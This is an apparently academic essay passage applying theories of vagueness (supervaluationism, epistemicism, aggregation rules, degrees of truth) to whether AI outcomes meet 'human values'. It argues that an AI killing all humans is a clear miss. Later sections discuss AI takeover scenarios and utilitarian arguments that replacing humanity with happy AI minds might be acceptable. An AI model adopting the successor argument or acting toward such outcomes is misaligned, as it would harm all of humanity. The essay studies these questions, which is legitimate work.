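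These three readings illustrate penumbral connections. "If Y meets human values, so does X" is true on all three, even though Y and X are both borderline. "X meets human values and does not meet them" is false on all three. It would be true if we could switch from R2 to R3 halfway through, but each reading must apply to the whole sentence. Someone who says that X "does and doesn't" meet human values is probably switching readings.

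Showing that X is not a clear hit doesn't show that it is a miss. Nor can we say "if X misses human values, then X is a clear miss", because on R3 X does miss them and yet it is not a clear miss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, supervaluationists must therefore give up some familiar rules of inference, including proof by contradiction in its usual form. Keefe offers weaker replacements, but Weatherson (2003), in *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"*, finds them too weak to prove even "if p, then p". Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, avoids many of these problems by defining a valid argument as one that preserves truth within each reading. The definition this replaces requires only that the conclusion be true on all readings whenever the premises are. This dispute is about how to reason from vague premises and doesn't change any verdict in the table.

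A more basic worry is that nobody who talks about human values means exactly R1, R2 or R3. David Sanford raised a general version of this worry in 1976, and Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore pressed it again twenty years later. They asked how we can learn what a vague word means by studying precise substitutes for it. Fine answers that people who understand a vague word already understand how it could become more precise, so its possible readings are part of its meaning. Varzi adds that we can also think of a vague language as just a cluster of precise languages that its speakers have never chosen between, so studying the readings is studying the language itself. Either reply seems good enough here, because we only want to find out whether the choice of reading matters. Varzi writes that when every reading gives the same answer, "our lack of precision turns out to be immaterial".

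### Other ways of combining the readings

Even if we accept the three readings, we might combine them differently. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) compare the options using the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how a court or an expert panel can combine its members' opinions. They call the readings "perspectives", and their results hold whether the perspectives differ because of vagueness, ambiguity or rival moral theories.

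One of their examples is a nineteenth-century New York court case about whether whale oil is fish oil. An inspector of fish oil demanded $75 from a fisherman for inspecting three casks of whale oil. In everyday speech at the time, "fish" included whales, but scientists classified whales as mammals. If both readings are admissible, a supervaluationist holds that "whale oil is fish oil" is neither true nor false.

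Subvaluationists reach the opposite conclusion, that "whale oil is fish oil" is both true and false, because they count a statement as true if it is true on at least one admissible reading and false if it is false on at least one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments suggest that people are about as ready to say "both" as "neither" about a borderline case. The court instead adopted the everyday reading and ruled for the inspector. List and colleagues call a rule that follows one reading and ignores the rest a "dictatorship", and they connect it with epistemicism, which also singles out one reading as correct.

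Their main theorem is about which rules satisfy five conditions. Each reading supplies a complete and consistent set of verdicts, true or false, on every sentence under discussion. A rule turns these sets into a single overall set, which may contain gaps ("neither") or gluts ("both"). The conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of complete and consistent verdicts.
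- Consequence-closed truth: whatever follows logically from overall truths is also an overall truth.
- Global unanimity preservation: if the readings agree on every sentence, the overall verdicts are the ones they agree on.
- Sentence-wise independence: the overall verdict on a sentence depends only on which readings make that sentence true.
- Sensitivity: no reading is irrelevant, so changing the verdicts on any one of them can sometimes change the overall result.

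Theorem 1 states that supervaluationism is the only rule that satisfies all five.

The proof is easier to follow than one might expect. Because of independence, we can describe a rule by listing the groups of readings that are large enough to make a sentence true overall. Closure under consequence implies that the list is the same for every sentence. Now suppose that two groups are on the list. Take one sentence that is true on exactly the readings in one group, and another that is true on exactly the readings in the other group. Both are true overall, so "both of them hold" must be true overall as well. But that sentence is true only on the readings that the groups share, so the shared readings must also be on the list. If we keep taking overlaps in this way, we arrive at a smallest group, whose agreement is both necessary and sufficient. Any reading outside it would never make a difference.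 Sensitivity rules that out, so the smallest group contains every reading, and a sentence is true overall only if it is true on all of them. (This version assumes a finite number of readings, but List and colleagues extend the theorem to infinitely many.)

Subvaluationism fails the condition about consequences. For a subvaluationist, "X meets human values" and "X does not meet human values" are both true, but "X does and does not meet human values" isn't, although it follows from them. List and colleagues show that if we replace this condition with a mirror image of it, subvaluationism is the only rule left. Under the replacement, roughly, if a true sentence implies that at least one of several others holds, then at least one of those others must be true. Supervaluationism fails this condition because it counts "X does or does not meet human values" as true while neither half is. The theorem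 therefore shows what we have to give up to avoid supervaluationism, not that supervaluationism is correct.

### Majorities and quotas

A majority rule looks like a sensible compromise, since it nearly always delivers a verdict. A sentence is true overall if it is true on more than half of the readings. X then meets human values by two readings to one, and Y misses them by two to one. List and colleagues use a table with three perspectives and two abstract sentences to show how such a rule can contradict itself. R1, R2 and R3 produce the same pattern:

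| | X meets human values | Y does not | X does and Y does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | true | false | false |
| R2 | true | true | true |
| R3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
| Supervaluationism | neither | neither | neither |
| Subvaluationism | both | both | both |

Under the majority rule, it is true that X meets human values and true that Y doesn't, but false that both claims hold together. The combined verdict is therefore inconsistent, even though each reading is consistent.

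We could require more than a bare majority, but how much more depends on the sentences. Let k be the size of the largest inconsistent set of sentences under discussion that would become consistent if we removed any one of them. List and colleagues show that a quota above (k − 1)/k always gives consistent results. In the table, "X meets human values", "Y does not" and "it is false that X does and Y does not" form such a set, so k is at least 3 and the quota must be above two thirds. With only three readings, that means all of them. With a hundred readings and k = 3, 67 would be enough. But two sentences could then each be true on 70 readings and true together on only 40, so we would accept each sentence but not their conjunction. Only supervaluationism, which sets the quota at 100%, avoids this.

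Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to count the readings of "human values". Someone might split R1 into two theories of welfare that agree about all four outcomes. Y would then be a hit on two readings and a miss on two, so it would no longer lose the vote, even though nothing about Y or human values had changed. But splitting R1 would not affect whether a verdict is unanimous.

### Why unanimous misses survive

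The rules disagree about X and Y, but they give the same verdict on Z. This is no accident, and we can prove it using only three of the five conditions, as List and colleagues point out in a footnote. Start from the fact that "Z misses human values" is true on R1, R2 and R3:

1. Imagine a situation in which the verdicts on R2 and R3 are all exact copies of the verdicts on R1. By unrestricted domain, the rule must also work there.
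2. In that situation the readings agree on everything. By global unanimity preservation, the overall verdicts are those of R1, so "Z misses human values" is true overall.
3. In the actual situation the readings disagree about X and Y. But "Z misses human values" is true on all three, just as in the imagined situation. By sentence-wise independence, its overall verdict must be the same in both. So it is true overall.

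The same steps show that "Z meets human values" is not true overall, which matters for subvaluationists, who might otherwise have accepted both. The argument doesn't use the conditions on which supervaluationists and subvaluationists differ. It covers both theories, majority rule, every quota above zero and every dictatorship. Here is what a few of these rules imply about the statement that an outcome meets human values:

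| Rule | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluationism | true | neither | neither | false |
| Subvaluationism | true | both | both | false |
| Majority | true | true | false | false |
| R1 alone | true | true | true | false |
| R3 alone | true | false | false | false |

Someone judging Z therefore doesn't need to choose between these theories first. A critic who denies that Z is a clear miss has to find an admissible reading on which Z is a hit, or reject one of the three conditions.

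Unanimity preservation is hard to reject. List and colleagues find that without it the main new options are rules that fix the overall verdict whatever the readings imply. Independence is easier to give up, but the result can be surprising. Suppose an outcome has to pass on welfare, wishes and control, and three readings set these standards at different heights. The outcome fails only on welfare on the first reading, only on wishes on the second and only on control on the third, so it is a miss on every reading. But if we first take the majority verdict on each standard, the outcome passes each by two to one, and we conclude that it meets human values. List and colleagues call rules like this premise-based. A committee that scores an AI system criterion by criterion and then adds up the results could make the same mistake, so it should also check whether the outcome passes as a whole on any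 single reading.

### Degrees of truth

Another approach treats truth as a matter of degree, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, argues that any accurate theory of vagueness needs this idea. It is appealing for a sorites series, where "this is a heap" can become gradually less true as we remove grains. Cobreros et al. explain that Smith replaces tolerance with a weaker principle called closeness. Roughly, "tall" must be about equally true of people who are about equally tall.

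One simple way to assign a statement a degree of truth is to take the share of readings on which it is true, though this has the same problem of counting readings. "The outcome meets human values" then has a degree of 1 for W, 2/3 for X, 1/3 for Y and 0 for Z, so W is still a clear hit and Z is still a clear miss.

A degree theory with the usual rules preserves unanimity for the simple statement that Z meets human values, but not for some combined statements. Under these rules, the degree of "not p" is 1 minus the degree of p, an "and" statement has the degree of its lowest part, and an "or" statement has the degree of its highest part. "X does and does not meet human values" then has a degree of 1/3, though it is false on every reading. "X meets human values or Y does not" has a degree of 2/3, though it is true on every reading. Fine raised the same objection with the pink and red blob.

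Smith's degree theory allows for completely false statements, but it doesn't settle whether "Z meets human values" is one of them. Suppose someone assigned that statement a degree of 0.02 instead of 0. They would need to point to something in the established use of "human values" that counts slightly in favour of Z. If they could, they would have gone some way towards describing an admissible reading on which Z is a hit, which would also matter to a supervaluationist. Otherwise, the 0.02 would be unmotivated. Even if 0.02 were right, the statement that Z misses human values would be 0.98 true, so the assignment would do little to defend Z.

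Critics of degree theories object mainly to the numbers. Keefe argues that if there is no fact about whether "Kylie is happy" is true, there is no fact about whether it is true to degree 0.314 either (the example is Weatherson's). Halpern (2004), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, asks where a figure like 0.3 could come from, and notes that "true to degree 0.3" is itself a precise claim. Smith answers this objection with his own theory, fuzzy plurivaluationism, which allows many acceptable assignments of degrees instead of one. X might get any degree from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the assignment. If Z gets degree 0 on every assignment, we are again checking whether the readings agree, but each reading now gives a degree instead of a plain verdict.

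### "There is a sharp boundary"

If the four outcomes are ordered W, X, Y, Z, the last hit is W on R3, X on R2 and Y on R1. "One of these outcomes is the last hit" is therefore true on every reading, so supervaluationists have to accept the odd result that it is true, even though we can't truly say of any particular outcome that it is the last hit. Similarly, in a full sorites series, it is true that some number of hairs is the largest a bald man can have, but for each particular number, it is false or indeterminate that it is the largest.

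This sounds like double-talk to many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the concern as one about "ontological honesty", because the supervaluationist asserts that there is a last day of childhood but then denies that there is really a sharp threshold. Keefe replies that "there is one" can be true without any particular instance being true. Fine compares it to "Herbert is bald or not bald", which is true on every reading, although which half is true varies between readings. Fine also suspects that people resist the idea of a last hair partly because any particular number would seem arbitrary, and that this has little to do with vagueness. One particular straw does break a camel's back, even though that seems just as arbitrary.

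These replies explain why the statement comes out true, but it still sounds odd. Weatherson, who is broadly sympathetic, would have liked Keefe to say more about it. The oddity concerns the stretch between W and Z. Z comes after the boundary on every reading, so we can disagree about what it means to say that a boundary exists and still agree about Z.

The point also exposes an equivocation in the argument that a vague target cannot be missed. Its first premise is that no line divides the outcomes that accord with human values from those that don't. A supervaluationist will call this false if it is taken literally, since there is a line on every reading. The critic presumably means that no particular line is determinately the right one. This is true, but it would put every outcome in doubt only if the possible lines were spread over the entire row, so that even Z accorded with human values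 on some readings.

Some philosophers deny that vague statements are true. *Vague So Untrue* defends a moderate version of this view, less radical than Peter Unger's claim that even "I exist" is untrue. On this view, "Z misses human values" is not strictly true either. But its defenders still distinguish vague statements that are fit to assert from those that are not. Truth on every admissible reading is a natural test for this, so they would still treat Z differently from X.

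Fine no longer accepts the 1975 theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine argued in 2020 that no case is borderline in isolation. On this view, vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases. We have to suspend judgement somewhere in a sorites series, but there is no specific case about which we must. If this is right, we should not have called X a borderline case without saying which other outcomes we are comparing it with. The objection still allows clear cases at either end of the series, and it depends on them, because without them we could judge every case in the series the same way.

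### When "admissible" is itself vague

Varzi calls the question of which readings count as admissible notoriously difficult. Keefe says little beyond requiring that they respect penumbral connections, and Fine officially takes the notion as a starting point without defining it. The notion also seems to reintroduce a sharp boundary between clear and borderline cases, where we would expect higher-order vagueness, because any statement is either true on all admissible readings or not.

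Keefe answers that "admissible" is itself vague, so there is no precise and unique set of admissible readings, and the line between clear and borderline cases is vague too. Weatherson objects that, on Keefe's own theory, every way of making "admissible" precise gives exactly one set of admissible readings. "There is a unique set of admissible readings" is therefore true however the word is made precise, which makes it true on that theory. The theory then implies that there is a unique set, but no set is determinately the one. Whether someone accepts this will depend on whether they were content with the earlier statement about boundaries, "there is a last hit, but no outcome is determinately the last hit", or found it dishonest.

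For someone judging an outcome, there is a practical way to deal with this, which is to run the test more than once. Suppose that we are not sure whether R1 is admissible. If it is, Y is borderline. If it isn't, Y is a clear miss. So Y may be a borderline case of a borderline case, like Fine's James, who has slightly fewer hairs than Herbert. Here is how the verdicts change when we leave out one reading at a time:

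| Readings used | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 and R3 | clear hit | borderline | borderline | clear miss |
| R2 and R3 | clear hit | borderline | clear miss | clear miss |
| R1 and R3 | clear hit | borderline | borderline | clear miss |
| R1 and R2 | clear hit | clear hit | borderline | clear miss |

Leaving out readings can turn a borderline case into a clear one, but never the reverse, because a verdict that holds on all the readings also holds on any selection of them. The strictest test therefore includes every reading that might be admissible. An outcome that misses on all of these is a clear miss however we decide which readings are admissible. Z is a clear miss by this test only if it misses even on the readings whose admissibility is doubtful.

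The test can also become circular. An admissible reading has to fit the established use of the words, which includes the clear cases. Someone who already regards Z as a clear miss could therefore reject any reading on which it is a hit, and then conclude that Z fails on every remaining reading. To avoid this, we should decide which readings to admit by looking at other cases. We can reject a reading on which human values consist in having as many paperclips as possible, because it conflicts with almost everything people say about their values. But if a reading fits how people judge medicine, war, parenthood and government, we have to keep it, even if we dislike what it implies about Z.

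## Treating the boundary as sharp but unknowable

Supervaluationists test an outcome against many readings because they think nothing makes any one reading correct. Epistemicists think something does, and that "human values" therefore has one sharp boundary, though nobody can find out where it is. Timothy Williamson's book *Vagueness* (1994) is the best-known defence of epistemicism.

### How a word could have a line that nobody drew

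Epistemicism's main attraction is that it keeps classical logic. Hawthorne (2022) explains in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* that "Herbert is bald or he is not" is true even if Herbert is a borderline case. Supervaluationists agree, but epistemicists add that "Herbert is bald" is either true or false. There are no truth-value gaps, so proof by contradiction works as usual. The sorites paradox also has a simple solution, which is that one of its premises is false because somewhere in the series a single grain turns a non-heap into a heap.

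It is harder to explain what puts the line there, since no speaker chose it. Williamson argues that a word's meaning depends on the whole pattern of its use, together with the speakers' surroundings, and that this fixes a precise boundary. No formula leads from the pattern to the boundary. He writes, "Truth conditions cannot be reduced to statistics for assent and dissent." So the boundary of "bald" need not be the point at which half of all speakers say "bald". Many people find this account hard to believe, partly because nobody can show how use fixes the boundary of even one vague word.

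*Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield 2016) quotes Williamson's explanation of why we can't know where the line is. Suppose someone says that being bald means having fewer than 3,832 hairs, and happens to be right. If people had used "bald" slightly differently, the line would have been at 3,831. The same person could easily have said the same sentence and been wrong, so the statement was a lucky guess. To count as knowledge, a belief needs a margin for error: it must not be false in situations very similar to the actual one. This also distinguishes vagueness from other kinds of ignorance. We don't know how many stars there are, but that has nothing to do with small changes in how people use "star".

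### The margin for error in numbers

Suppose that 100 possible outcomes are ordered from best to worst, and that number 60 is the last that accords with human values, though nobody knows this. Suppose also that slight changes in how people use the phrase "accords with human values" could have moved the boundary by up to five places either way. A judge can then know that an outcome is a miss only if it would be a miss with the boundary anywhere from 55 to 65.

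| Outcomes | In fact | Can anyone know this? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–55 | hits | yes |
| 56–60 | hits | no |
| 61–65 | misses | no |
| 66–100 | misses | yes |

A judge who calls outcome 63 a miss is right but doesn't know that it is a miss, because the boundary could easily have been at 64, which would have made 63 a hit. A judge can know that outcome 70 is a miss, because no boundary between 55 and 65 would make it a hit. People can therefore recognise 35 of the 40 misses.

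If human extinction is outcome 100, the boundary would have to move 40 places to make it a hit, which is eight times the margin. A judge can know that it is a miss without knowing that the boundary is at 60. The example assumes that extinction belongs at the far end. The margin covers small differences in how people use words, but it does not account for a judge putting the outcomes in the wrong order.

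We also can't know exactly where the knowable misses begin. Outcome 68 is a knowable miss, but it would have fallen inside the margin if the boundary had been at 64. So a judge can know that 68 is a miss without being able to know that they know it. Knowing that they know requires a second margin. Only outcomes from 71 onwards have room for one, and outcome 100 has room for seven margins in total. This is how epistemicists account for higher-order vagueness.

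A supervaluationist who accepted every boundary from 55 to 65 as a reading would get the same clear hits and clear misses. The two theories disagree only about the ten outcomes in the middle, which the supervaluationist calls neither hits nor misses.

### Misses that nobody could recognise

Epistemicists reject the first premise of the objection that a vague target cannot be missed, because they hold that every outcome is a hit or a miss. They can also reject its conclusion. On Hawthorne's account of epistemicism, a true sentence is determinately true if slight changes in how its words are used would not have made it false. Outcome 63 is then a miss but not determinately a miss, and outcome 70 is determinately a miss.

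This wins the argument quickly, but it depends on a theory that most critics of alignment would reject. It also implies that an AI that brought about outcome 63 would have missed its target, even though no evaluator could ever establish this. Dougherty finds such facts especially strange in ethics. If you have promised to be punctual, it is hard to imagine that there is an exact minimum number of cents you must be willing to spend on a taxi, and that nobody can know it, particularly if moral facts are supposed to guide what people do. Cristian Constantinescu similarly argues that a reason for acting must be something that the agent could come to know with good enough reasoning. The same worry applies to an AI's developers, who can't avoid a miss that they have no way of detecting.

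Hawthorne replies that unknowable moral truths follow from ordinary logic and some banal facts. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second, but not for five minutes. By classical logic, there must be some number of seconds that is permissible when one more is not, and nobody knows what it is. A supervaluationist can answer that no particular number is determinately the last, so there is no particular fact that anyone is missing. But the problem is less peculiar to epistemicism than it first appears, because rival theories may have hidden boundaries too. If some statements are neither true nor false, for instance, there may be a last true one before the gap begins. In *How to Resist Epistemicism*, MacFarlane (2019) concedes that many of the alternatives are committed to unknowable boundaries, and tries to develop a theory without them.

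Williamson also limits the claim of ignorance to humans. A being with much greater cognitive powers might know where the boundary is, and Hawthorne adds that people could learn it from such a being if its answers to questions they could check had impressed them enough. If a very capable AI played this role, its record would show that it is competent, but not that it knows where the boundary is. People can check only outcomes 1–55 and 66–100 for themselves, and a perfect record on those fits a boundary at 57 as well as one at 60. The AI might also be the one whose conduct is in question.

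Unknowable misses can still matter to people. Hawthorne says that someone facing a borderline act can fear that it is wrong, or assign some probability to its being wrong, but can't reasonably deliberate for long in the hope of finding out.

### Whether there has to be a single line

Someone may accept that every outcome is a hit or a miss and still reject the idea of a last hit. Watson (2026) argues in *Vagueness: Two Myths* that epistemicists can take this position. People usually accuse them of denying that vague words tolerate small changes and of believing in sharp borderlines. Williamson accepts both charges as drawbacks of the theory, while Watson thinks both are mistaken.

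Watson argues that our intuitions about tolerance support only a generalisation with exceptions, like "dogs bark". It can be true in general that a speed slightly below a fast speed is still fast, even if this fails somewhere. The sorites argument needs every step to hold, so such exceptions block it.

To show how there could be no borderline, Watson describes wallpaper that fades from black to white but was printed by an old dot-matrix printer using only black and white dots. In the grey middle the dots are mixed, so no line has only black on one side and only white on the other. Borderline cases might be scattered in the same way. Watson's own model uses a continuous range, but in the series of 100 outcomes, outcome 58 might be a miss and outcome 62 a hit. People apply vague words erratically in the middle of a series, and Watson says that if use determines meaning, we should expect the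 meaning to be erratic there too.

This replaces one kind of arbitrariness with another. A man with more hairs may be balder than a man with fewer, because the arrangement matters too. But if outcomes are ordered by how good they are, all things considered, it is hard to see how outcome 58 could fail a target that the worse outcome 62 meets. A supervaluationist would say that no admissible reading allows this. For judging extinction, though, it makes no difference which version of epistemicism is right, because the scattering is confined to borderline cases and the outcomes at the far end all miss the target.

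### Knowledge, words or the world

Few people would mind if the boundary of "bald" depended on how their neighbours talk, but this kind of dependence is harder to accept for moral words. In Schoenfield's example, it is wrong to amputate one person's arm to save one other life, but permissible to do it to save a billion. No exact number of lives seems to mark the change, so some numbers in between are borderline. They could be borderline because of a limit on our knowledge, or because something is unsettled in our words or in the world.

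Schoenfield argues by elimination that moral vagueness must come from the world if a robust form of moral realism is true. On this form of realism, moral truths are necessary, and moral properties belong to the deep structure of reality, whatever anyone thinks or says about them. Vagueness is in the world, or "ontic", if it would remain even for an all-knowing speaker of a perfect language.

Suppose first that slight changes in use can change what "permissible" refers to, as Williamson's explanation requires. Schoenfield imagines a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data about how their community uses the word. The couple analyse the data, find that this use is compatible only with readings that permit the abortion, and are relieved. It seems absurd that such data could settle a moral question, even if they might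 settle who counts as bald.

If slight changes in use don't change what "permissible" refers to, something else must fix its reference, such as the role that moral words play in deciding what to do. If that role picks out one precise property, "permissible" isn't vague. If it leaves several possibilities open, Schoenfield argues, they would be open even in a perfect language, so the vagueness is in the world.

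Hawthorne replies that the anthropologist story rests on a misunderstanding of epistemicism. Since no formula derives a word's boundary from its use, the couple could know every fact in the survey and still not know whether the abortion is permissible. Also, knowing which property a word stands for is different from knowing whether a particular act has that property. This seems a good answer on Williamson's behalf, although a realist may still dislike the idea that "permissible" would have stood for something else if people had talked a little differently. Hawthorne points out that the word may instead stand for a single natural property despite such differences in use, as "conscious" perhaps does. There would then be an exact number of lives that justifies the amputation, and we might never know it, but by Williamson's standards this would be ignorance rather than vagueness.

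*Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* (Sud 2019) defends the view that moral vagueness is in our words. On Sud's account, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to go from "that act is wrong" to blaming the person who did it. How people apply the word to particular acts does not affect what it refers to, so survey data are irrelevant. But two precise properties that differ only over, say, amputating an arm to save five people may justify blame equally well, or "blame" may itself be too vague to settle which of them "wrong" refers to. In either case, "wrong" is vague even though each property is precise. A realist who accepts this account has to accept a multitude of almost identical moral properties, which Sud admits may not be attractive.

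Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, also locates the vagueness in words but lets their reference shift. Use contributes to the shift without controlling it, much as human activity contributes to global warming without determining the exact temperature. For example, "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding. Wen says that survey data can't settle a moral question if use is only one influence on reference. Wen illustrates different readings of "permissible" with a philosopher who supports abortion and an activist who opposes it, but those two may simply disagree about abortion, which is no evidence that the word is vague. Wen also acknowledges that the account fits a minimal moral realism better than the robust kind Schoenfield has in mind.

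Schoenfield offers no independent defence of ontic vagueness, and says that readers who can't accept it may give up robust realism or moral vagueness instead. The argument applies in full if an AI's target is what is morally right, but matters less if the target is what people in fact care about. That target depends on people by definition, so we can place its vagueness in our words or our knowledge without threatening moral realism. In both cases the dispute is about the middle of the series. Schoenfield's own example runs from an amputation that is clearly wrong to one that is clearly permissible.

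### Investigating, deciding, or neither

How people can sensibly respond to an unclear case depends on the source of the unclearness. If the boundary is sharp but unknown, the natural response is to look for evidence or to hedge. Evidence can show where the outcome is, though not where the boundary is. Early reports may place an outcome between 62 and 80. If fuller reports narrow this to between 72 and 76, people can know it is a miss. If they narrow it to between 62 and 64, further investigation can't settle whether it is a miss.

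Hedging is still possible when the boundary is unknown. Suppose someone gives equal probability to each of the eleven boundaries from 55 to 65. Outcome 63 then has an 8 in 11 chance of being a miss and outcome 58 a 3 in 11 chance, while outcome 55 is certain to be a hit. An AI that can choose should be willing to give something up to reach 55. This reasoning assumes that there is a fact about where the boundary lies.

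If our words leave the boundary unsettled, there is no such fact in the middle of the series, and people can choose where to draw the boundary. A developer whose specification says "serious harm" can announce that financial losses above a certain amount count. As long as the amount is within the admissible range, nobody can show that the choice is mistaken. This works less well for moral words. On Sud's theory, a community that agreed to call the doubtful amputation "wrong" would not change what "wrong" refers to. On Wen's theory it might, but nobody could be sure. On either theory, people could introduce a more precise word, but they would then have to explain why anyone should care about it as much as the old one.

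If the world itself leaves the question unsettled, people have to choose an answer, because even complete knowledge would not reveal one and a new definition would only replace the question with a different one.

Silk (2019) argues in *Theories of vagueness and theories of law* that theories of vagueness make less difference to law than people often think, and that epistemicists too can see value in leaving hard cases to later adjudicators. A court that hears a case later will know more about the particulars, and its ruling gives everyone a rule to plan by. An epistemicist will add only that the ruling may have drawn the line somewhere other than the word's original boundary.

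### Whether an uncertain AI assumes a hidden fact

A system that learns what people want typically starts with several hypotheses about their preferences, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes what people say and do. The probabilities add up to one, as though exactly one hypothesis were true. This seems to assume a hidden fact, and Dobbe and colleagues associated preference learning with epistemicism for a similar reason.

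An AI that assumes a sharp boundary can become almost certain about a case that looks borderline. Suppose it asks 1,000 people whether outcome 60 accords with human values, and 520 say yes. The AI assumes that there is a correct answer and that each person independently has a 55% chance of giving it. It starts with even odds. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. There are 40 more "yes" answers than "no" answers, which brings the odds to about 3,060 to 1, so the AI is more than 99.9% sure that the outcome accords with human values. A split this close to even is what we would expect from a borderline case.

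Williamson would object to this as much as any supervaluationist would. The AI has assumed that there is a hidden fact and that people can detect it, at least slightly. Epistemicists deny the second assumption.

The remedy is to give the AI a third hypothesis, that the case is borderline and people are equally likely to say yes or no. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, the same 1,000 answers make "borderline" about 73% probable and "hit" about 27%. The third hypothesis doesn't say whether there is an undetectable fact or no fact at all, because the two predict the same answers. So an AI can be uncertain about human preferences without assuming a hidden fact, provided that its hypotheses leave room for borderline cases. (The AI would still have to rule out an even split between two camps with firm views.)

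Another sign that an AI treats the boundary as sharp but unknowable is that it classifies an outcome as borderline and keeps trying to discover whether it was really a hit. Sud observes in *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions* that once we accept that Harry is borderline bald, it would be confused to keep wondering whether he is bald. Being unable to find out isn't enough to make wondering confused, since we can still be curious about the seventeenth significant digit of the temperature at the hottest point inside the sun, which nobody can measure. An AI that kept investigating a borderline outcome would be treating its status as a hit or a miss as the same kind of undiscovered fact.

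Sud points out that questions about what to do are an exception. Regina is on her way to a party she has promised to attend, and a stranger with a moderately important need asks for help that would make her miss it. She can reasonably go on wondering what she ought to do, even if she knows that the case is in the middle of a sorites series and that she will never find the answer. Sud's explanation is that people who have to act can't drop the question of how to act. This doesn't require a hidden fact, even though it feels as if there is one. An AI that keeps asking which outcome to bring about may be in Regina's position, in which case its persistence would not show that it assumes a hidden answer.

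## Showing that an outcome is a clear miss: human extinction

People who call human extinction a clear miss have to show that it misses on every admissible reading of "human values", whichever theory of vagueness they prefer. This is harder than it sounds, because "human extinction" covers very different outcomes, and some people would welcome some of them.

### Looking for the exception

We can test whether an outcome is a clear miss in four steps:

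1. Describe the outcome fully, including what happens to people, whether they wanted it, and what is left afterwards.
2. List the readings of the target that have some claim to be admissible, including doubtful ones.
3. Check the outcome against each reading.
4. Search for a reading that the list left out and on which the outcome would be a hit.

Most of the work should go into the fourth step, because a single admissible exception shows that the outcome is not a clear miss, while another reading that agrees with the rest adds very little. People who would welcome the outcome are most likely to know of an exception, so their statements are a good place to start. Nobody can prove that a list of readings is complete, but the verdict becomes more reliable the longer people search for an exception and fail to find one, as does the claim that a drug has no serious side effects.

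The first step matters because a loose description leaves room for exceptions. "Everyone dies" could refer to a massacre, or to a century in which people choose not to have children. Outcome Z, in which AI kills everyone and nothing that feels remains, also needs more detail. Suppose that:

- The AI kills everyone now alive, although they want to live.
- It keeps no copies of their minds and leaves behind nothing that feels.
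- Life on Earth, for people and animals taken together, would have been worth living.
- The AI could have left everyone alone.

Adding details is fair as long as none of them states that the outcome is a miss, but the verdict then covers fewer outcomes. Without the last detail, for example, the AI might have killed people to spare them something worse, and we would need a further argument to call that a miss.

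### A standard that needs no boundary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, sets a very low standard for it in "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.) He would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he even writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He does not ask for alignment on "exact human values", good answers to moral dilemmas that divide reasonable people, or certainty that an AI won't kill everyone.

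The AGI also has to carry out a very large task that stops other people from building an AGI that destroys the world. Otherwise, something that does nothing, such as a sponge, would meet the standard. Yudkowsky thinks that current techniques are not on course to meet even this standard. We can doubt that prediction and still use the standard to judge outcomes.

Nobody can say exactly which outcomes are hits on a given admissible reading of human values, but the standard for a clear miss doesn't require that. If outcomes in which an AI kills everyone are misses on every admissible reading, they are clear misses, wherever the boundary between hits and misses lies on each one. People can still disagree about whether to kill one person to save five, because that disagreement only affects where the boundary lies.

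Yudkowsky's minimum can show that an outcome is a clear miss, but it doesn't work as a definition of success, because he chose it to make a point about how hard alignment is. An AI that killed all but a hundred people would meet the minimum, and it would still be absurd to say that the outcome accorded with human values.

A critic may reply that Yudkowsky has swapped "human values" for a different target, "leave someone alive". Missing the second target shows that an AI has missed the first only if B and every H(r) are separate. Most people would assume that they are, but some would not.

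### People who would accept a successor

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the total welfare in it, regardless of species. Some of them argue that a world of unaligned AIs need not be worse than one of aligned AIs. Unaligned AIs may well be conscious, since consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, and most theories of it don't require a biological brain. If developers train them largely on human data, their concerns may not be very alien. Most people are also not utilitarians. Few want to create happy minds for their own sake, and many would rather preserve nature than use the land to support more welfare. So aligned AIs, which share human preferences, might not produce more welfare than unaligned ones.

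If this is right, outcome Y, in which AI kills everyone and replaces them with more numerous happy minds, could be a hit on the welfare reading. Carlsmith points out in *Being nicer than Clippy* that utilitarianism is in theory "omnicidal, too", because human bodies are not the most efficient way to turn atoms into pleasure. Y would then be in B but also a hit on that reading, so Yudkowsky's standard would be slightly too broad for the strictest test. The argument doesn't affect Z, because nothing in Z can feel anything.

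Utilitarians who argue this way can also accept that the wish not to die is strong and widespread, and that an AI with human preferences would probably keep people alive. If they do, they agree that Y misses what people want and deny only that this makes Y worse.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to such views in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, part of an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They care about non-human minds too, but they doubt that a superintelligent AI would be conscious, or would fill the universe with flourishing minds if it were. In a parable by Soares, an AI kills everyone and then builds galaxies full of complex puppet shows with nobody there to watch. These doubts are a reason to expect Z rather than Y, but they don't affect whether either is a miss. Yudkowsky and Soares also call wiping out humanity "a grotesque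 tragedy in its own right", which would make Y a miss however happy the successors were.

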